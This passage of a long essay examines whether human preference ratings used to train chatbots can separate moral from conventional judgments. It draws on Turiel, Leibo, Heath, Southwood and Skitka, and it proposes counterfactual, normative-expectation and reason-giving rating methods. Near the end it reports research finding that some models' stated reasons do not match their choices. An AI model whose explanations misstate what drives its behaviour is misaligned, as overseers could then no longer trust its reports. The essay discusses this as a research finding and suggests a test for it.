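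Leibo and colleagues use the same ideas to explain the pattern Turiel found. Through repetition, people absorb some norms so thoroughly that they follow them automatically and can't state them precisely. When such an implicit norm conflicts with a rule people can state, they usually follow the implicit norm, at least in private. People therefore come to regard their most deeply absorbed moral norms as unconditional, and other norms as dependent on what people expect. Some of Haidt's interviewees condemned a family for eating its dog but couldn't explain why. On this theory, an implicit norm prohibited eating the dog, while a rule the interviewees also accepted, that harmless and fair acts are permissible, allowed it.

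But repetition can't fully explain why people moralize some well-learned norms and not others. People absorb few norms more deeply than the words of their native language, yet English speakers readily accept that dogs could have had another name. Four-year-olds get dressed for school every morning and may seldom see a classmate hit hard, yet they often say that a teacher could allow pyjamas but not hitting.

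Leibo and colleagues allow that every lasting society may need norms that limit harm or promote equality, as Turiel suggested, but they take no position on this. If he is right, their theory can still include something like his distinction, between norms that a society could replace and norms it could not do without. They firmly claim only that much of what people consider appropriate is arbitrary, which someone who believes in a deep difference between cruelty and bad manners can accept.

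### What ratings would record if the theory were right

If norms are patterns of approval, a thumbs-up could be a small part of what the model has to learn, and not just a sign of what is right. The theory also predicts that newcomers who observe a society's sanctions will adopt its norms, and a model in training is a kind of newcomer. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to learn from the signals people use with one another, including emotional cues.

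However, a rating would count towards a norm only if it belonged to a widely shared pattern. The man who skipped his sister's wedding approved of the chatbot that blamed her, but most strangers would not. Developers can also deliberately keep raters' own approval out of the data. Leibo and colleagues point out that raters may work more like jurors than voters, applying the company's instructions and setting aside their own preferences. Their ratings then reflect the company's standard, regardless of what people elsewhere approve of.

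Preference learning also discards much of what a sanction contains. In the 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues stress that a sanction, unlike a numerical reward, is meaningful information. "Stop, she's crying" and "we don't wear that here" both express disapproval, but a child learns different things from them.

Even someone who thinks morality is entirely conventional therefore needs to know more than what raters approve of. She also needs to know which norms take precedence and how widely they apply, because people make claims about both when they call a norm moral. Raters' comparisons can show which norm takes precedence when two conflict, as honesty and courtesy did in the pharmacist's letters, but they show little about how widely a norm applies unless raters judge the same act in different places.

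### Moral rules as a kind of social norm

The philosopher Joseph Heath also thinks that moral rules are social norms, and he criticises the use of Turiel's work to show otherwise. In *Morality, convention and conventional morality*, he observes that anthropologists and sociologists widely accept this view, while moral philosophers have mostly resisted it. Many of them cite Turiel as proof that moral rules are fundamentally different.

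Heath argues that Turiel claimed much less than this. Turiel classified much of what philosophers traditionally call morality as either conventional or "multidimensional", a broad middle category. He also defined convention so narrowly that most social norms, including the standard rules of etiquette, fall into the middle category. Heath thinks Turiel failed to distinguish genuine conventions from norms with conventional elements. Taking off one's shoes in a friend's house might be an example of the latter, because the gesture is arbitrary but the respect it shows is not. If most norms are like this, comparing hitting and wearing pyjamas shows how two extremes differ but little about the rules in between.

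That weakens one argument for a sharp division, but it doesn't establish that moral rules are social norms. Heath makes a more positive case in *Following the Rules*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he traces morality, etiquette and even the rules of reasoning to a single human disposition to imitate others and punish those who don't conform, sometimes even when doing so harms the punisher. Heath represents this disposition as a higher-order preference that gives social rules a certain weight against ordinary desires. A man who wants the last slice of cake might leave it because the rule against taking it outweighs his appetite, and the same mechanism would stop him from stealing a wallet.

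The reviewer is not persuaded that moral judgments are about the social rules that govern our interactions, and has known people who were committed to rational thinking but not to the core of any real morality. This is only an anecdote, and a single disposition could apply to some rules and not others. The evidence from neuroscience is also mixed. Leibo and colleagues cite a study in which harmful and conventional transgressions activated some of the same brain regions. They also cite one in which psychopaths did not show the difference that one of those regions usually shows between moral and non-moral stories.

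### The grounds of a judgment

Nicholas Southwood, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argued in 2011 that moral and conventional judgments differ in what the person judging takes to justify them. A conventional judgment rests at least partly on a presumed social practice, and a moral judgment does not. As W. A. Edmundson explains in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Southwood rejects the two usual ways of drawing the distinction, which are by logical form, such as whether a judgment is universal, and by subject matter, such as respect for persons.

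Edmundson's example of a breach of convention is passing the port to the right at a dinner where the custom is to pass it to the left. A host who objects must eventually mention the custom. Practices can also matter to a moral judgment, but only indirectly. Driving on the right in Britain is wrong because it could kill somebody, and that judgment is moral even though the danger arises from the British practice of driving on the left.

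On Southwood's view, a rater who marks down hitting only because the school forbids it has made a conventional judgment. Sorting acts into moral and conventional topics is therefore an unreliable way to classify ratings.

Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, also reject the idea that norms are a special kind of convention. They argue that conventions mainly help people coordinate, while norms make people accountable to one another. If a group of friends always meets for lunch at the same spot, the convention ends when they stop going there, but a norm against littering can survive a great deal of littering. Leibo and colleagues have a good reply, since their theory requires only the disapproval to be conventional, and people who litter can still disapprove of littering.

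The reply doesn't settle why people disapprove. Leibo and colleagues say that people are following precedent, whereas someone making a moral judgment in Southwood's sense might point to a victim's pain. These answers are compatible if the first is about what causes the disapproval and the second is about what justifies it. A girl may have learned from other people's reactions that hitting is wrong, and now give the victim's pain as her only reason. Southwood doesn't rule out that all moral judgments are ultimately conventional and that people mistakenly project them onto the world. The two views disagree more directly about what a moral judgment claims, which is easier to see when a person disagrees with her whole community.

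### A villager who condemns the burning

Suppose a woman in the invented village says it is wrong to burn a newcomer's hand. The council hasn't yet abolished the custom, and she knows that all her neighbours approve of it.

Southwood's account easily describes her judgment, which rests on the child's pain and not on a village practice. A neighbour who defends the burning because the village has always welcomed people this way is making a conventional judgment. The account fits what both of them say, but it doesn't tell us which of them is correct, and Southwood doesn't say what else a judgment needs to be moral.

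The 2024 theory has more trouble explaining her judgment. If calling an act moral means saying that the community approves of it, then calling the burning wrong presumably means saying that the community disapproves. She knows that is false, yet she isn't lying, and a poll of the village would not change her mind. Heath faces the same difficulty if moral judgments are about the rules people actually live by.

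The theory's best answer is that she is trying to change the pattern of approval, not report it. Leibo and colleagues describe Rosa Parks, the Black woman who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Alabama in 1955, as a "norm entrepreneur", someone who breaks a norm publicly to weaken its support. Such attempts often fail, because a norm depends on how many people react. But some villagers may privately hate the burning and keep quiet to avoid trouble. If the woman speaks up and suffers little for it, a second villager has less to fear from doing the same, and a third has even less.

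Change can then be fast. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25% of the group. In a village of 400 adults, that would be 100 people, though a custom with moral weight may be harder to change than a convention in an experiment. A change in the law can also come before a change in attitudes. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, and researchers used those differences to find evidence that legalisation itself changed attitudes. The council's ban might likewise turn people against the burning, even if most of them didn't oppose it beforehand.

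Heath's answer gives her arguments a larger role. He compares morality to a boat that its crew must rebuild one plank at a time, so that critics always rely on some existing norms while they replace others. The villagers may already condemn anyone who burns a child on any other occasion, and the woman can ask them why a welcome should be different.

Both answers explain how she could win, but not how she could have been right before she won. A neighbour who wanted the village to burn both hands could use the same methods. In the 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues say that implicit norms change through repetition, not reflection, and are no more likely to follow sound arguments than unsound ones. Heath can say that the woman has the better argument if the village's other norms support her, but in a consistently cruel village few of them would. Parks is an easier case for both theories because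 many people around her already condemned segregation.

If morality is the prevailing pattern of approval, a model trained on the villagers' ratings would be correct to rate the burning as acceptable before the change and as wrong afterwards. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to reject the claim that moral statements are statements about what the community approves of, though the account of how approval spreads could still be correct.

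### Approval of a special kind

Expressivist philosophers keep the connection between morality and approval but avoid the problem with the reformer. They hold that a moral judgment expresses the speaker's own attitude rather than describing the community's. When the woman says the burning is wrong, she expresses her disapproval, and a poll of her neighbours can't contradict that. She can also say the burning would still be wrong even if she came to approve of it, because she now disapproves of it in that imagined case too. Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, adds that the function of moral talk is to put pressure on people's choices, which makes it much like a sanction.

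But the woman also disapproves of her neighbour's singing, so expressivists have to say which kind of disapproval is moral. Hume's answer was that we feel moral disapproval when we consider a character in general, apart from our own interests. Strong disapproval isn't necessarily moral, since she may hate the singing more than she minds a small lie. Disapproval of something harmful isn't necessarily moral either, since a man may object to the burning only because the screams wake him up.

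Allan Gibbard proposed in 1990 that judging an act wrong is connected with thinking that it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to feel angry. This is more promising, because few people think a neighbour should feel guilty about singing out of tune. But a guest who uses the wrong fork may feel embarrassed, so Gibbard needs to distinguish embarrassment from guilt. Defining guilt as the feeling of having done something morally wrong makes the explanation circular, while defining it only as an unpleasant feeling about what one has done would include the guest's embarrassment.

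Moral disapproval may differ from other kinds in extending to everyone in the same situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Alasdair MacIntyre, inspired by Jean-Paul Sartre, argued in 1957 that many moral judgments do not extend this far. Sartre had described a young man torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The man might decide that he ought to stay without thinking that every son in his position should. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein went further and denied that moral judgments need share any one feature, arguing that "moral" covers cases linked by overlapping similarities, as "game" does. If they were right, expressivists should stop looking for one special attitude and describe a cluster of related ones.

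An expressivist can consider everything a person feels, including guilt, anger and reactions to imagined cases, and still find it hard to say which disapproval is moral. Someone who interprets ratings faces the same problem with much less evidence. With a better theory of moral approval, developers would know what to look for, but they could not recover feelings that nobody recorded.

### Standards agreed for a role

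Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet normative standards suited to their social roles, rather than to target preferences. The relevant stakeholders would negotiate and agree on these standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant, not at whatever its user prefers. One of their reasons is that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not determine which preferences are acceptable. A standard for the pharmacist's chatbot could require it both to state the mistake and to be courteous, so courtesy would no longer make up for leaving out the dose.

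This may not turn everything into convention, even though the parties could have agreed on something else, because they may have moral reasons for what they agree to. If a standard binds the chatbot only because people agreed to it, a judgment that the chatbot broke it is conventional by Southwood's criterion. But patients want the truth about a wrong dose because it could hurt them, and they would have this reason without any agreement. By contrast, they might accept either a formal or a chatty tone.

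Under the proposal, the distinction between moral and conventional judgments would therefore appear in the negotiators' reasons instead of the raters' choices. It may be easier to see there, since people who propose a rule usually have to argue for it, while a rater only has to pick an answer. But the distinction could be lost again if the agreed standard listed honesty and tone as requirements without recording which of them the parties would have been willing to give up.

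The outcome also depends on who takes part. In the village, the hosts, the council and even the newcomer's parents might agree to keep the burning, while the child is too young to negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods, among others, and contractualist philosophers often ask which rules a person could reasonably reject, whether or not she has accepted them. The child could reasonably reject the burning because it hurts, but the stakeholders would have to count her pain as a reason against a custom that every adult in the village approves of.

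## Rating questions that could separate the two

If developers asked raters for more than a choice between two answers, raters could reveal some of the reasons people give when they negotiate a standard. Psychologists and economists already have questions that might help, though they designed most of them for other purposes. At best, these questions identify judgments that raters hold independently of custom, which can still be mistaken. For example, a person can believe in beating disobedient children whatever the neighbours think.

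### Supposing that the rule is gone

Developers could turn Turiel's question about the teacher's permission into a rating task. A rater would score an act under the current rule or custom, then answer a counterfactual question about how she would judge it if that rule or custom were different. In the formula for the pharmacist's letters, u = m + 1.5c, a rater's approval (u) depends on moral merit (m) and fit with convention (c). If she imagines that no convention applies, c becomes 0 and m should stay the same.

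Suppose wearing pyjamas to school is morally neutral and hitting is a serious moral wrong, but both break school rules to the same degree.

| Act | m | c | Approval with the rule | Approval without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing pyjamas | 0 | −2 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 |
| Hitting | −3 | −2 | −3 − 3 = −6 | −3 |

Both scores rise by 3, the amount the broken rule had counted against each act. This leaves m, which the developers could not have worked out from any number of ordinary choices.

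The same question reverses the result for the letters. If raters imagine that nobody expects any particular greeting or tone, their approval of the gracious letter falls from 2.5 to −2, and their approval of the blunt one rises from 0.5 to 2. The blunt letter now leads by 4 points, so a rater picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4)), about 0.98. Developers who still care about courtesy could train one reward model on these choices and another on ordinary ones, and use the second only to choose between letters that score acceptably on the first.

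All this depends on raters imagining the change properly, and Royzman, Landy and Goodwin's experiment with pyjamas at work suggests that some people don't. A rater who only half imagines it might move c from −2 to −1. She would then give the pyjamas −1.5, and the developers would mistake a breach of custom for a minor moral wrong. A practice question could catch some of these raters, since someone who says it would be wrong to drive on the left even in Australia has probably misunderstood the task. Explaining the task again would be better than dismissing her, because dismissing everyone who struggles with hypothetical questions could leave a narrower group of raters.

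Acts that do harm only because of a convention are a harder problem. A raised middle finger humiliates someone because people understand it as an insult. Suppose a rater gives it m = −2 and c = −1, for an approval of −3.5. If the developers ask her to imagine that the gesture has no conventional meaning, it no longer insults anyone, so m and c both rise to 0. The gesture then looks just like the pyjamas, even though she objected to humiliating somebody. The developers would have to ask her to suppose instead that the gesture is still an insult but no rule forbids insulting people. Her approval should then be −2.

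Bill's spitting at the dinner table creates the opposite difficulty, because a rater may still imagine that the guests mind even after the hosts have lifted the rule. A good counterfactual question must therefore specify both whether a rule forbids the act and how people feel about it.

The questions could be about harm instead of wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking whether torturing a puppy would still be harmful if everyone in the community thought it was OK. Such a question may be easier to answer, but it assumes that only harm can make an act morally wrong. It would miss the judgments of Berniūnas's participants, who gave moral answers about acts they considered harmless.

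Nobody appears to have published a preference-training experiment in which raters chose again after imagining that a rule no longer existed. There is some evidence that changing what raters have in mind changes their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that priming people shifted their beliefs about what an AI agent could do and their preferences about its behaviour. That study did not test the benefits in a full training run on human ratings, and changing a belief about an agent is easier than imagining a society without one of its customs.

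### What I think and what others think

Developers could instead ask raters about the society they live in. Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes between what a person thinks people ought to do, what that person expects others to do, and what that person believes others think people ought to do. An approval rating can mix all three. The rater who privately thinks smacking is wrong could give her own view in one answer and her estimate of other people's views in another.

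Economists can measure the second of these with a method that Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published in 2013. Participants rate how socially appropriate each possible action in a situation is. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explains that participants earn money for matching the most common answer among the other participants.

Suppose the reward is £5, and the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that most people will call smacking "acceptable". Answering "acceptable" would earn her £4 on average (0.8 × 5), while giving her own view, "wrong", would earn her at most £1 on average. The payment encourages her to set her own opinion aside.

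This is deliberate, because Krupka and Weber wanted to measure social approval. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), they thought of people as torn between their own interests and what they believe others would approve of. They rated the social appropriateness of each action numerically and used the ratings to help explain behaviour in experiments such as the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money with somebody who has no say. People most often consider an equal split the most appropriate, although this can change if the person dividing the money earned it.

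The method would be a good way for developers to learn about conventions, such as whether a letter from a pharmacy needs a greeting. The 2026 study used it to measure what people consider acceptable when a language model plays such games on their behalf, but did not train a model on the answers.

Developers can't use the same payment to get people's own moral views, because they have no correct answer to check those views against. Paying raters for agreeing with one another would again lead them to predict other people's views instead of reporting their own. Selecting raters for agreement has a similar effect. Coyne reports that the InstructGPT researchers tended to reject prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This was reasonable for a company that wanted raters to apply its own standard, but the people who disagree are especially informative if the aim is to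 learn what raters think independently of local opinion.

*Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) reports that personal norms can differ from social ones, and that people often follow their personal norms when they act unselfishly towards strangers in anonymous, one-off interactions.

If a rater sees nothing wrong with pyjamas but thinks others would object, her low rating reflected a custom she doesn't share. If she condemns smacking in a town that accepts it, she isn't simply reporting local opinion. But disagreeing with local opinion doesn't make her view moral. A man who disapproves of bare feet in a seaside café may be applying the customs of the town he grew up in.

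For many acts, a rater's own view will match the view she expects others to hold. She may think hitting is wrong and expect others to agree, and she may give the same answers about wearing pyjamas where a dress code forbids them, because she approves of the code. Asking both questions would not separate these cases, and Social Chemistry 101's separate labels for judgment and expected agreement had the same limitation. Asking what she would think if there were no dress code might separate them.

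Coyne mainly recommends dividing rating into separate dimensions and designing a suitable procedure for each. To find out whether a community considers something offensive, developers would need a representative group of raters and should keep the percentage who say yes. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, a majority vote records only "offensive" and omits that 40% disagree. To find out whether something is actually harmful, developers would need raters from a wide range of situations, because outsiders may not anticipate how a decision hurts the people it affects. A majority vote is easier to defend here, since many judges who are each right more often than not are usually more accurate together than one of them alone.

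In a 2022 training project that Coyne described, DeepMind researchers partly separated the questions by asking raters whether an answer broke particular rules, including one against threatening statements and one against giving financial advice. Threatening a user would presumably be wrong even if the company allowed it, whereas the ban on financial advice depends at least partly on what the company wants its chatbot to do. Recording the two violations separately keeps them from being combined into one low score. But somebody would still have to decide which rules are moral, because the raters only said whether an answer had broken them.

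### Asking how moral a view is

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, uses a more direct method and asks people how far they hold a view as a moral one. Researchers commonly ask how much a person's feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, to moral principles and to fundamental questions of right and wrong (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021, *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*). People answer each question on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). A rater who gave a 2 both to wearing pyjamas to school and to leaving a classmate out of a game might answer mostly 1 about the pyjamas and mostly 4 about the classmate.

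This method doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which issues are moral. Some people see abortion as a question of right and wrong, some follow their church's teaching on it, and some just want the option in case of an unwanted pregnancy. People's views can also change. Many people treated smoking as a matter of taste 50 or 60 years ago and now see it partly in moral terms. The method suits ratings because one rater might object to a chatbot's answer on moral grounds while another finds the same answer distasteful.

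The scale would add little if people used "moral" only to mean "strong", so researchers also measure how certain people are of a view and how important it is to them. After controlling for such differences, researchers still find that people tend to regard their moral convictions as objectively true and valid for everyone. An analysis of 21 issues found that moral conviction had a correlation of 0.50 with seeing a view as objectively true and 0.44 with seeing it as universal. The second figure is more relevant to Turiel's idea of generalizability. Conviction accounts for only about 19% of the variance in how universally people apply their views (0.44² ≈ 0.19), so the scale can't replace a question about whether a view holds in other places.

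Moral convictions also seem to make people less willing to defer to authority. In 2006, the US Supreme Court decided a case about whether states could allow doctors to help patients die. The strength of people's moral convictions about the practice was a better predictor of whether they accepted the decision than their earlier opinion of the Court. In an experiment, people read about a legal decision and filled in a questionnaire with a pen they were supposed to return. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had gone against their moral convictions. Stealing the pen shows a lack of deference to the law, but it doesn't show that people were acting on a higher principle.

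The evidence on majority pressure is more mixed. *Opposing torture* (Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, 2012) studied 163 psychology students who opposed using methods such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. Each student expected to discuss the subject with four others and first read their opinions on a computer. The researchers had invented these opinions. About half the students read that all four supported the methods, and the rest read that three supported them and one was slightly opposed.

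On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support), the students' average position moved from −2.28 before the experiment to −0.20 when they reported it to the group, and 80% of them expressed less opposition than before. When they answered again in private, the average was almost the same (−0.23), so most had not softened their answers only to avoid an argument.

Students with stronger moral convictions gave in less, even after the researchers allowed for certainty, importance and religious conviction. Each extra point on the five-point conviction scale went with 0.32 points less support for torture in front of the group. The expected difference between students at the bottom and top of the scale is 1.28 points (4 × 0.32), compared with an average shift of 2.08. Having a single ally went with 0.86 points less support. Adding conviction to the analysis explained 2% more of the variation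 in what students told the group. This experiment suggests that moral convictions protect people only partially against such pressures, although Skitka and colleagues write that they appear to "inoculate" people.

Later experiments also found that people conform on moral questions. *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023) reported that a group of strangers in a video meeting influenced people's judgments on half the dilemmas. *Online Moral Conformity Revisited* (Fedorov and Steshova, 2025), a Russian follow-up, concluded that moral conformity is stable across cultures. Its dilemmas included some like the trolley problem, in which one person's death would save several others. Many participants may have had no convictions about runaway trolleys, but raters will also see plenty of questions they have never thought about, so developers should at least collect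 each rater's answers before showing her anyone else's.

A moral conviction score also doesn't measure whether the conviction is right, and strong convictions can make people careless about how they achieve their aims. In one experiment, participants read about a defendant who died. Those who were certain of his guilt thought his death equally fair whether he was executed after a proper trial or killed by a vigilante before it. If developers gave extra weight to ratings with high conviction, they might teach a model to excuse cruelty in a good cause. It would be safer to use the scale to identify what kind of objection a rater has than to decide how much the objection should count.

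### Answers that change between sessions

The methods described so far all rely on comparing one answer with another, which is difficult if people's answers change anyway. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with moral choices. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as how many children depended on the patient, how many years of life the transplant would add, and whether the patient had committed violent crimes.

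Each session had 60 choices. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order to make people less likely to remember their previous answer. The results cover the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, they changed their response to the same choice about 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient.

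Raters' inconsistency matters for counterfactual questions. Suppose 25% of raters change their verdict on an act when asked to imagine that the rule against it is gone. If 15% would have changed it on simply seeing the original question again, the rule may explain only a small part of the result. Developers can check this by repeating some questions unchanged. The problem should be smaller for plain cases of cruelty than for choices between kidney patients, because people were more consistent when the choice was easier.

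Some changes may also be improvements. Many participants came to rely more heavily on the feature they considered most important, perhaps because they were tired, or perhaps because they had worked out what they really thought. Models trained on people's choices predicted the least consistent participants less accurately. With one common method, similar to the reward models that developers use for chatbots, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most consistent one.

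Raters can answer consistently and still misread the question the developers meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency, even if the developers meant "emotionally supportive". Similarly, a rater who always takes "harmful" to mean "rude" could answer identically in every session while judging manners rather than harm. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the question, or using statistical methods to look for groups who understand it differently.

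Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone often can't show why a person changed her mind, even when researchers follow her over several sessions. They want future studies to collect people's reasons as well.

### Collecting reasons, or writing them down

A rater who prefers the blunt letter could add "otherwise she'll keep taking the wrong dose", while one who prefers the gracious letter could add "the other one doesn't even say hello". These comments separate the two objections in line with Southwood's account, under which a judgment is conventional if it rests at least partly on a social practice. Such comments would also help with the middle finger, because a rater who writes "it humiliates him" gives a moral reason even though the gesture depends on a convention.

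People are not always good at explaining their moral views, which is one reason Skitka and colleagues ask only how moral a view is. Raters might also give whichever reason sounds best, as Blair suspected his prisoners of doing. "It's disrespectful to the patient" could be an honest moral objection to the missing greeting or a more impressive way of saying that letters ought to have one. Developers could then ask whether the letter would still be disrespectful if pharmacists never used greetings, but that brings back the difficulties of counterfactual questions.

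Developers can also write the reasons themselves. Anthropic previously used a list of separate principles, but its January 2026 constitution for Claude mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes matters. Developers might write, for example, that a chatbot should tell patients about mistakes in their medicine because patients need to know this to protect their health, and that it should use whatever tone the patient finds comfortable. The explanation shows that the chatbot can change its tone from one patient to another but can't leave out the mistake. It could also help in cases the developers did not foresee, such as a patient who already knows about the mistake and has asked not to hear about it again.

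This is the most practical of the methods and the only one a leading developer is known to use on a large scale. But the explanations express their authors' moral views, which can be as mistaken as anyone's. Someone in the invented village could write a long and sincere explanation of why a child needs to be burned to feel welcome.

Conventions can also re-enter when a model applies the principles. Coyne argues that in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's earlier method, the designers' preferences shape the principles, but the model interprets their wording using its original training text. Its idea of what counts as "harmful" may therefore reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or a mixture of both. A principle that mentions a patient's health leaves less room for convention than one that just forbids harm.

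Coyne also describes two variants that get their principles from different sources. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, such as one chosen to represent the public, chooses the principles. This could make them more legitimate, but the group might list politeness next to honesty without saying which depends on custom. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model works out principles from raters' choices. If most raters picked the gracious letter, the model might infer "write warmly" or "don't alarm patients". Both fit the choices, but the raters may have had neither in mind.

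A model might also learn to repeat the explanations without acting on them. Kasat and colleagues found a mismatch between some models' stated reasons and their choices, which persisted across model sizes and prompt wordings. Their way of matching choices to stages of moral development was doubtful, but developers can run a simpler test with the pharmacist's letter. They could tell the model in one case that patients in some country find greetings insincere, and in another that pharmacists there never admit mistakes. If the model is following the explanation's reasons, it will leave out the greeting in the first case and still mention the wrong dose in the second.
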